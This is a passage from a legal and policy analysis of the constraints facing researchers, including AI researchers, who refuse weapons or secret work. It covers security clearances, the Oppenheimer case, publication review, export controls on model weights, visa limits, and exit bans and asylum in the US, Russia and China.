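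That hearing depends on having a sponsor. If a contractor dismisses an engineer while officials are investigating a complaint about her, the case may stop because she no longer needs access to classified information. The complaint stays on file, and she may have no chance to answer it until another employer sponsors her. Few employers want to hire someone for classified work and then wait a year to learn whether she will be cleared.

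### Whether an objection can count against her

Adjudicators throughout the executive branch apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. The Department of Energy has adopted these guidelines, so they also govern clearances at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

None of the thirteen guidelines mentions refusing an assignment or opposing a weapon, and adjudicators may not discriminate on the basis of religion. But they weigh everything they know about a person, and must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. Several guidelines could affect an objector, depending on what she does:

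- Guideline A, on allegiance, covers sabotage, sedition and support for people who use illegal means to influence the government. Henderson (2019), a specialist in clearance cases, reads it as concerned with unlawful speech or action. Peaceful opposition to a weapon should not come under it.
- Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers taking or seeking a job with a foreign government.
- Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers dishonesty, "disruptive" behaviour, breaking a written commitment to an employer and refusing to answer an investigator's lawful questions.
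- Guideline K covers mishandling protected information, including a company's proprietary information.
- Guideline L covers paid or voluntary work for organisations that analyse, discuss or publish material on defence or protected technology. It could reach a campaign against autonomous weapons, although she can resolve the concern if a security office finds no conflict or if she stops.

Suppose two engineers decline to work on a drone's targeting software. The first tells her manager privately, moves to another team and answers an investigator's questions about her refusal truthfully. The second joins a sit-in, sends a reporter an unclassified but confidential design document, and does not mention that he volunteers for a foreign campaign group. An adjudicator could revoke the second engineer's clearance under Guidelines E, K and L without discussing his beliefs, but would need some other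 basis for doubt about the first.

One possible basis for denying a clearance is the strength of the researcher's objection. Adjudicators have to predict whether someone will keep secrets, so an investigator has an obvious reason to ask an engineer who calls a programme murder whether she would ever expose it. A truthful "no" and a good record with secrets ought to be enough. If the adjudicator is not persuaded, *Egan* makes it very hard to get a court to overturn the decision.

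### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, on both technical and moral grounds, against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the effort anyway in January 1950. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its letter of charges covered his past Communist associations, his false statements to security officers, and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

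A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the majority's reasoning on the hydrogen bomb. The majority accepted that he had not openly opposed the project after Truman's order or declined to cooperate. But they complained that he had hurt recruitment by never letting other scientists know he had abandoned his opposition, and that the work would have gone faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. They called his conduct "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt".

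The dissenter, chemist Ward Evans, found no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb. He thought Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the government had cleared him. Many scientists objected to the idea that a loyal adviser could owe the government enthusiasm. An FAS newsletter recorded a protest letter from 214 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory alone.

On 29 June, one day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) also ruled against him, by four votes to one. The majority dropped the board's argument about enthusiasm, writing that he had been entitled to his opinion in 1949 and that they had attached no importance to it. They relied instead on "fundamental defects" of character and on his continuing association with Communists. In the most serious incident, in 1943, he lied to an army intelligence officer about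 a Soviet attempt to obtain secrets, to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier. Oppenheimer admitted the lie.

The Commission still used the hydrogen bomb dispute as evidence of dishonesty, including Oppenheimer's testimony about it in its list of his falsehoods. He had testified that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, but did not mention a letter from an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, who could not conclude that the country should hold back.

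Thomas Murray, who voted against Oppenheimer, wrote the clearest defence of a scientist's right to object. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) argued that moral opposition to government policy "need not make a man a security risk" and that the government cannot command enthusiasm. He nevertheless called Oppenheimer disloyal for disregarding the rules on associations and obstructing security officers. Smyth (1954) dissented in the same document, arguing that the only proper question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years and had no evidence that he had ever done so.

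The Commission's stated reasons do not fully explain why the case arose. The Chevalier lie was serious and would trouble an adjudicator today under Guideline E. But the responsible authorities had known about most of the incidents the Commission cited for years and had kept trusting Oppenheimer. The dispute over the bomb was much newer, and Smyth described the charges about it as the most important in the original letter. Oppenheimer's opposition probably led officials to reopen his file, where they found enough to rule against him without relying on that opposition. The same could happen to an outspoken researcher with an old lie or an unreported friendship.

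On 16 December 2022, more than fifty years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She concluded that the Commission had followed a flawed process that broke its own rules, and that its leaders seemed more concerned with discrediting him in the debate over nuclear weapons than with protecting secrets. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. Her order corrected the record but did not change *Egan* or the "any doubt" standard.

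### What a former researcher may publish

A researcher who has resigned may say that she left because she will not build weapons, and she may criticise government policy, but she may not reveal classified details, even if they are the reason she left. If the project's existence is classified, she may not confirm that it exists.

Some former employees must also show their writing to the government before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst in Saigon at the end of the Vietnam War, had promised to submit any writing about the agency for review. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the chaotic American evacuation, without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had to surrender all his profits from the book, about $140,000,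 because he had broken his promise. The justices decided the case without hearing oral argument.

The SF-312 by itself does not require review of everything a person writes. People with access to the most closely guarded intelligence sign a further agreement that requires review of material related to their secret work, and agencies such as the CIA and the NSA impose their own rules. Reviewers may remove classified information, but not criticism that merely embarrasses the agency. Delay is a common complaint, and a researcher may get her article back too late to join a debate over next month's budget. Five former officials challenged the system as vague and slow, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

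A deliberate leak can lead to prison, whereas a breach of contract leads to financial liability. Under the Espionage Act, a person who wilfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence, and the Act has no public-interest defence.

Daniel Hale served in the Air Force's drone programme and later worked for an intelligence contractor. He came to believe the strikes were immoral and gave a reporter classified documents about them. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison and told him he could have spoken out against the killing without taking any documents. Hale was free to leave his job, and his reasons resembled those of many objectors, but neither fact protected him from punishment for disclosing the documents.

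### Research done without a clearance

The government can ordinarily classify information only if it owns or controls it, or if somebody produced it for the government. A company that trains a model with its own money and staff does not thereby create classified information. Four criminal laws can still reach people who never held a clearance:

| Law | How it could apply to private research | Longest prison term |
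|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793 | The researcher wilfully discloses closely held information relating to the national defence | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | She discloses classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | She discloses data on designing nuclear weapons or producing nuclear material | Life if she intends to harm the United States, 10 years if she has reason to believe she will |
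| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | She or her employer applies for a patent and the government orders secrecy | 2 years |

The Espionage Act does not apply easily to independent research. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on American aviation for a German company from magazines, trade fairs and other lawful sources. A researcher who builds a dangerous system from published papers could rely on that ruling. Her legal position would be weaker if she had also drawn on secret military work done at her laboratory.

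The Atomic Energy Act covers a narrow subject but restricts much more information about it. It treats "all data" about the design of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it, and the government has long argued that this includes privately produced data. In 1979 it persuaded a judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

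The rules on Restricted Data pose no risk to ordinary AI research. But an engineer who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear warhead might produce Restricted Data on her own laptop, and publishing the model's successful answers to prove that it is dangerous could be a crime. She would be wise to involve the Energy Department before she starts.

The Invention Secrecy Act takes effect only after someone applies for a patent, so it does not cover a training method that a laboratory keeps as a trade secret or publishes without applying for one. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had developed without any classified information. The government withdrew the order within weeks after the university protested. An order lasts one year but can be renewed, and the inventor may claim compensation.

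The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, is considering rules that could require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to a Reuters report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the effort to a secret regulatory regime.

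If Google stops the work, a mathematician there has to stop too, but she could resign and continue it at a university, subject to her duty to keep Google's secrets. A clearance requirement would affect her more. If she refused to apply, she would probably lose the assignment but commit no offence. If she accepted, she would take on lifelong secrecy in a field where she had published freely, and might later struggle to show which ideas she had before she signed. A rule that applied to mathematicians with no government contract would probably need a new statute, and they could challenge it under the First Amendment.

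### Reporting classified wrongdoing

Someone who believes a secret programme is illegal can complain to people authorised to hear about it. Paragraph 10 of the SF-312 nondisclosure agreement preserves an employee's rights to communicate with Congress or report to an inspector general. FAS identifies this paragraph as an addition to the earlier form.

Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general finds the concern not credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly after giving notice and following instructions for doing so securely. Pentagon contractors outside the intelligence agencies can use the contractor whistleblower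 law, as long as anyone who receives classified material has the right clearance.

An urgent concern must involve something like a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress. The statute excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An NSA engineer could therefore report that her model was unlawfully searching Americans' messages, but she could not use the procedure merely to argue that the agency should not build such a model.

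The agency can also obstruct the process. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress because the Justice Department said it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after the dispute became public.

The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected complaint. An employee can appeal within her agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the result. The panel can recommend, but not order, that the agency restore her clearance, and she cannot take the matter to court. She still has more protection than an ordinary employee has under *Egan*, but like most whistleblower laws, this one protects employees for reporting, not for refusing work.

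### Working for a foreign government afterwards

Most people who have held a clearance may work for whomever they like after they leave, as long as they keep classified information secret. Section 3073a of Title 50 sets tighter limits for people who held intelligence positions that their agency has designated as especially sensitive. For 30 months after leaving such a position, they may not take certain jobs with a foreign government or with a company that a foreign government largely controls or finances. The ban is permanent for a few countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials can grant temporary waivers, but a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

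Congress strengthened the law after former American intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack computers and phones. In 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges under other laws, including export controls on technical help to foreigners.

An AI researcher who resigned from the NSA in protest could immediately join a private company in London or a university in California, but she might have to wait two and a half years before advising a friendly government's security services. Section 3073a would usually not cover an engineer at Google or OpenAI who had only a clearance for a Pentagon contract, because she had never held a designated intelligence position.

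## Export controls, passports and exit bans

Section 3073a limits whom former intelligence staff may work for. Export controls apply to many more engineers, including those who never held a clearance, and restrict what they may teach foreigners or do for them. An American who quits a weapons project can ordinarily travel abroad, but she may commit a crime by doing the same work there. Russia and China can also stop some of their scientists from leaving.

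### Exporting what a person knows

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations mainly cover civilian goods, software and technology, many of which also have military uses. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a person can export it without sending anything across a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, or describes a controlled manufacturing process to him, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Colleagues who are permanent residents or have asylum don't count as foreigners. The rules also leave out published information and basic research that scientists are free to publish, so most academic work on machine learning has never needed a licence.

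The State Department's arms regulations, which cover items designed for military use, are stricter. An engineer needs permission to give a foreigner technical data about a weapon or to provide a "defence service", which means helping or training a foreigner to design, build, test, repair or use a weapon. The department has long held that such help can require permission even if the engineer relies only on public information.

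In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, under the arms regulations for conduct that would be ordinary in most university departments. While working under an Air Force contract on using plasma to control the flight of drones, he let graduate students from China and Iran see technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. He went to prison on a four-year sentence.

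These rules give a foreign researcher no right to refuse military work, though in practice they often exclude her from it. They matter more to an objector who moves abroad. An American who leaves a missile company to build civilian rockets in Munich may use the physics she learned at university, but she needs a licence to tell her new colleagues how her former employer's guidance system worked. Wilful violations of either set of rules carry up to twenty years in prison.

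### Working for foreigners

Some American rules restrict a person's work even when she brings no controlled technology. The main one is section 744.6 of the Commerce regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR). A "U.S. person" is a citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, an American company, or anyone physically in the United States. U.S. persons need a licence to support certain foreign activities, including by taking a job they know may assist those activities.

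The rule originally covered nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. In March 2021 the government specified what counts as support and extended the rule to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner urged companies to build the expansion into their compliance programmes.

The effect of US export controls on individuals became obvious in October 2022. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced that Americans would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. This requirement took effect five days later. According to press reports at the time, Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American engineers to stop developing components and machinery. The Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers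 in China, and the memory manufacturer YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

Americans working in chip development in China could stay in the country and take other work, but they needed a licence to keep their jobs. In 2023 BIS exempted people working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries, so the restriction now falls mainly on Americans employed by Chinese firms. They can still escape it by giving up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the head of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had returned to Chinese citizenship by 2025, according to the company's annual report.

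Section 744.6 does not appear to generally forbid an American AI researcher from working for a private Chinese company. She would need a licence if she knew that her work would help Chinese military intelligence. BIS warned that training AI models for that purpose could count, in a May 2025 policy statement listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model may not know which Chinese agency will use it, and whether she needs a licence could depend on what her employer told her.

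The 2021 settlement in the Project Raven case, over hacking for the United Arab Emirates, involved the arms regulations. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke first worked in the Emirates for an American contractor with State Department permission. In 2016 they moved to an Emirati company for higher pay, although they had been told they would need a separate licence. Their team then developed tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

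Prosecutors treated this as providing defence services without a licence, and also charged the men with conspiring to commit computer fraud. They agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men paid a penalty, cooperated with investigators, and accepted limits on their future work and a permanent bar on holding American security clearances.

Lori Stroud, another American on the team, had come from the NSA. She discovered that the operation was spying on Americans and objected. She told Reuters in 2019 that managers then put her on leave and took her passport, and that she could not go home for two months. American law could punish her colleagues for doing the work, but it did not protect her from a foreign employer who did not want her to leave.

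### Model weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

A trained model's weights are easy to copy, and anyone who has them can run the model, so the American government has tried to control their export. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence requirement for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. This was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the official in charge told his staff not to enforce the rule.

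The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months. In 2026 the law firm Pillsbury still advised exporters to check transactions against it. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the special classification for model weights.

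A departing engineer who takes model weights would probably be stealing a trade secret. No published export classification now singles out model weights, but she could still break sanctions or the rules on military intelligence, depending on who received the copy. A model designed for a weapon could also fall under the arms regulations.

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, "including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees". Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

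Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5, the restricted version, but not from those on the more widely available Fable 5. Soon afterwards, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the government would remove the controls.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several doubts about the order's legality. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions, the latest in 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which it apparently thought it already had. Part of the order relied on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia,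 but the order applied equally to Canadian and Chinese citizens. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

The case against the order is strongest for customers who only type questions into a model. It is weaker for Anthropic's foreign researchers, who may see source code and unpublished methods, because the deemed export rule has covered such material for decades. The government would still have to show that the information counts as controlled technology.

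For those two weeks, a foreign researcher at Anthropic needed a government licence to access a model she might have helped to build. A nationalized AI effort could use similar orders to exclude foreigners from sensitive work. A foreign researcher who objected to the work might welcome being excluded, unless her visa depended on the job.

### The time limit after a visa holder quits

An H-1B worker can ordinarily stay in the United States for up to sixty days after her job ends, or until her permitted stay expires if that is sooner. Immigration officials can shorten this period. She can't work during it, though she can start a new job as soon as the new employer files a proper petition for her. Researchers on O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability, and L-1 visas, which are for transfers within a company, have the same limit.

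An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker early must by law offer to pay the reasonable cost of her journey home, but it owes her nothing for the journey if she resigns. An objector who can safely wait to be dismissed may therefore avoid paying her own fare, but she would then have to explain the dismissal to her next employer.

Export controls can slow a foreign researcher's search for a new US employer after she leaves a job. In an H-1B or O-1 petition, the company must certify whether it needs an export licence to let her see its technology. It may need one for a chip designer from Iran but not for a French colleague. She generally has up to sixty days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, which is a short time to get a licence.

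Recent graduates often work on a student visa instead. They may be unemployed for a total of 90 days, or 150 with the extension for science and technology degrees, including any days between earlier jobs. In Britain the Home Office usually gives a sponsored worker 60 days. Holders of the EU's Blue Card for skilled workers get three months, or six if they have had the card for at least two years.

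### American passports

American citizens need a passport for almost any trip abroad, so refusing to issue one could work much like an exit ban. The State Department once did this to scientists because of their politics. In 1952 it denied a passport to Linus Pauling, a chemist and prominent critic of nuclear weapons, who planned to attend a scientific meeting in London. He received one in 1954, in time to collect the Nobel Prize.

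In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ended most refusals of this kind. The State Department had denied the artist Rockwell Kent a passport over his alleged Communist associations. The justices held, by five votes to four, that freedom to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs.

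The leading case on passport revocation is *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and drive them out of the countries where they worked. In 1979, while he was living in West Germany, the Secretary of State revoked his passport. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. It accepted a regulation that allows revocation when a citizen's activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy, and it did not require the government to hold a hearing first.

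Agee lost because he had repeatedly revealed secrets and promised to continue, and a researcher who only refuses to work is doing nothing comparable. The government would have a better argument against a researcher who moved abroad and built a military AI system for a hostile state. A researcher who joined an ordinary foreign laboratory would fall between these two cases. Officials could claim that her skills alone threaten national security, but a court that agreed would be stretching *Agee* beyond its facts.

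The department can also revoke the passport of someone wanted on a federal felony warrant. In 2013 it revoked the passport of Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance. He had already reached Hong Kong, and he was later stranded at a Moscow airport for more than a month before Russia let him stay.

As of December 2026, there was no public record of the United States taking a passport from anyone for declining AI or weapons work. It did, however, keep Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, in the country because of what he knew. Qian lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and tried to go home. Immigration officials ordered him not to leave, detained him for about two weeks, and then restricted his movements for five years. He left in 1955 and later led China's missile programme.

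Under the federal regulation 8 CFR 215.3, officials may still stop a foreigner from leaving the United States if an enemy or potential enemy might use their technical or scientific training against the country. The person can ask for a hearing. No published case appears to involve an AI researcher, but the government would not need a new law to try to stop foreign AI staff from leaving for a rival.

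### The right to leave a country

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is "free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right by law if necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The Human Rights Committee said in General Comment 27 (1999) that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose, and that a state may not stop someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'".

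The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar rule, Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention, to people who really had known secrets. One of them, Bartik, had worked for a Russian state design bureau for rocket and space technology and had signed undertakings about secrecy and travel. He left the bureau in 1996 and then asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. Russian officials refused to give him one until 2001.

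In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Bartik's rights by barring him from travelling abroad. The court could not see how the ban protected state secrets, since he could have passed them on without leaving the country or meeting anybody. Russia had also promised to abolish such restrictions on private travel when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996. The court reached the same result in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), about a former military officer who had served at the Baikonur launch site. It explained that the ban had made more sense when the Soviet state also controlled its citizens' letters and contacts with foreigners, but that the officer could now send secrets abroad by telephone or email.

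This reasoning about disclosure seems even stronger for AI, where a stolen training method may be a few pages of code. But a government that confines its best AI researchers may worry less that they will reveal a secret than that they will spend the next ten years working for a rival, which would be much harder to do from home. A court would have to decide whether preventing this is necessary for national security. During a war, the German or French government could present evidence about a handful of people with rare skills. In peacetime it would struggle to justify a ban on private visits, because requiring a return date or an agreement not to work abroad would interfere much less with the person's life.

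Britain has signed but not ratified Protocol No. 4, so a researcher in London could not rely on these rulings directly. It has ratified the covenant, but British courts do not enforce it as domestic law.

### Russia's limits on people who know secrets

Russia kept its travel restrictions after losing both cases. Article 15 of its 1996 law on leaving and entering the country lets the authorities restrict travel by people who have had access to information classified top secret or higher, if their contract allows it. The restriction can last up to five years from the person's last contact with such information, and a government commission can extend it to a total of ten.

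The restriction period runs from the last contact with classified material, so an engineer who has qualms about a missile project would be wise to ask for unclassified work early. She could then serve part of the restriction while still employed. If she stays on the project until she resigns, she will have the whole period left to serve. Since December 2023, people under such restrictions have also had to hand over their foreign-travel passports, which makes it harder to leave quietly.

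Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so someone refused a passport today, as Bartik was, could not take the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still binds Russia, but the Human Rights Committee can only state its views and ask the government to follow them.

### China's secrecy periods and exit rules

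China also restricts people after they leave secret work. Under its state secrets law, a departing employee enters a secrecy period during which she may not take certain jobs or go abroad in breach of the rules. The period begins when the employer approves the departure and usually lasts three to five years for core positions, two to three for important ones and one to two for the rest. It does not apply to employees of private companies without state secrets, who can ordinarily resign on thirty days' notice under China's labour law.

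Since 15 September 2026, China's commerce ministry and other central departments have been able to stop a citizen from leaving the country if she has violated export controls or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This power comes from Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation. Two other exit bans in the article last between six months and three years, but the article states no limit for this one.

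Officials must tell the person in writing why she can't leave and how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. AI researchers could easily fall within this exception, and might then learn of a ban from a border guard who can't explain it.

The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) interpret Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, so officials may not use it against someone merely because of her occupation or employer. They still list AI researchers among the people who should take particular care, and advise companies to review the plans of employees who intend to join foreign competitors. China's internet regulator tried to calm the public by saying that people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to fear (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

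The travel limits reported at Chinese AI companies depend on a person's job. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter and says officials chose individuals they considered strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports.

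By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), which summarises a second Bloomberg report. Newtalk stresses that this was not a general ban, and that nobody outside the government knew whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources expected the list to grow, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

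Nearly all the public evidence comes from one news agency's anonymous sources. Their accounts are plausible because China has long controlled the travel of state-company executives and scientists in sensitive fields, and it blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus in April 2026 to keep technology from leaving. But outsiders do not know how many people the travel limits cover, how often officials refuse permission, or whether the limits continue after someone quits.

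The legal basis is also unclear. If Song and Guan are right, Article 4 does not authorise a travel ban on a researcher who has broken no rule. Officials may instead be relying on pressure through employers, or on Article 12 of the older exit law, which lets central departments stop people whose departure might endanger national security. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that new foreign investment rules have also restricted sending technical personnel across borders since July 2026, which could apply to a company that moves an objecting team to Singapore.

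China's system is harder for a researcher to plan around than Russia's. A Russian engineer can read the restriction in her contract before she signs it and work out when it will end. A researcher at DeepSeek could take a job with no mention of state secrets, become strategically important because her model did well, and only then learn that she needed permission to attend a conference. China has also not ratified the covenant, so Article 12 does not bind it.

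### Whether a researcher who flees could get asylum

A researcher who gets out of her country may be afraid to return. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An effective exit ban therefore also keeps her from asylum. If she escapes, showing that she broke the law by leaving is not enough to make her a refugee.

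EU law specifically protects people who face punishment for refusing military service in a conflict where that service would involve war crimes. The leading case concerns Andre Shepherd, an American who enlisted in the US Army, serviced Apache helicopters near Tikrit in Iraq, and returned with his unit to Germany. In 2007, facing a second deployment, he deserted because he believed the war was illegal and that the helicopters he repaired would be used in war crimes. He applied for asylum in Germany the next year.

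In *Shepherd v Germany* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice favoured Shepherd on one point, holding that the protection covers all military personnel, including mechanics and other support staff. He could qualify without firing a weapon himself if his work would give indispensable support to the preparation or execution of war crimes.

The rest of the judgment made his claim very hard to win. He had to show that such crimes were highly likely, and the court thought this less plausible where a Security Council mandate covers the operation, or where the state prosecutes war crimes by its own soldiers. Desertion also had to be the only way to avoid taking part, so a soldier who could have applied for conscientious objector status but did not would normally fail. Shepherd had not applied because the American procedure is open only to people who oppose all war, and he did not. A Munich court rejected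 his claim in 2016.

A civilian AI researcher has a more basic difficulty, because she has not refused military service. The court included support staff, but they were all members of the armed forces. A programmer conscripted into an army laboratory could rely on *Shepherd*, but one the state ordered into a private company probably could not. She might argue that the difference is artificial if both write the same targeting code. A researcher who was free to resign would fail even on a generous reading, because she could have avoided the work without fleeing.

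She would also have trouble proving a link to war crimes. Repairing helicopters in a war zone contributes indirectly to the killing, and improving a general-purpose model usually contributes much less directly. An engineer who adapts a system for a unit already known to bomb hospitals would have the strongest case.

A civilian has a better chance of refugee status if she bases her claim on political opinion rather than on the provision on military service. A Chinese researcher might refuse to build software that identifies members of a persecuted minority, say publicly that the programme is wrong, and leave in defiance of an exit ban. If the authorities would imprison her as an enemy of the state, she may qualify as a refugee whatever the law calls her offence. Under the UN refugee agency's handbook, severe punishment for leaving without permission can support a claim when the person's reasons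 for leaving are connected with one of the five grounds in the Convention. If she left quietly for a better salary, she would struggle to connect a long sentence with her opinions, even if it was unjust.

Governments do not always describe people who refuse military work as political opponents. In a 2020 case about a Syrian who had fled conscription, the EU's Court of Justice held that there is a strong presumption that a government will see someone who refuses to serve in a war full of atrocities as an opponent. A civilian researcher could ask a court to apply the same presumption, but no EU ruling appears to have extended it to laboratory work.

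A researcher's past work could count against her asylum claim. The Refugee Convention excludes people if there are serious reasons to think they have committed war crimes or crimes against humanity, which can include knowingly helping others commit them. The more directly she says her software contributed to killing, the more carefully an asylum officer will ask when she learned of its use and how soon she stopped working on it.

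American researchers are the least likely to win refugee status abroad. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 against Jeremy Hinzman, an American soldier who had fled to avoid the Iraq war, because he had not first made full use of the protection available in the United States. An American engineer who can resign, sue and publish her objections would fail for much the same reason. Her case would be different if Congress drafted her into a laboratory, made refusal a crime and left her no exemption, but she would still have to show that the punishment amounted to persecution.
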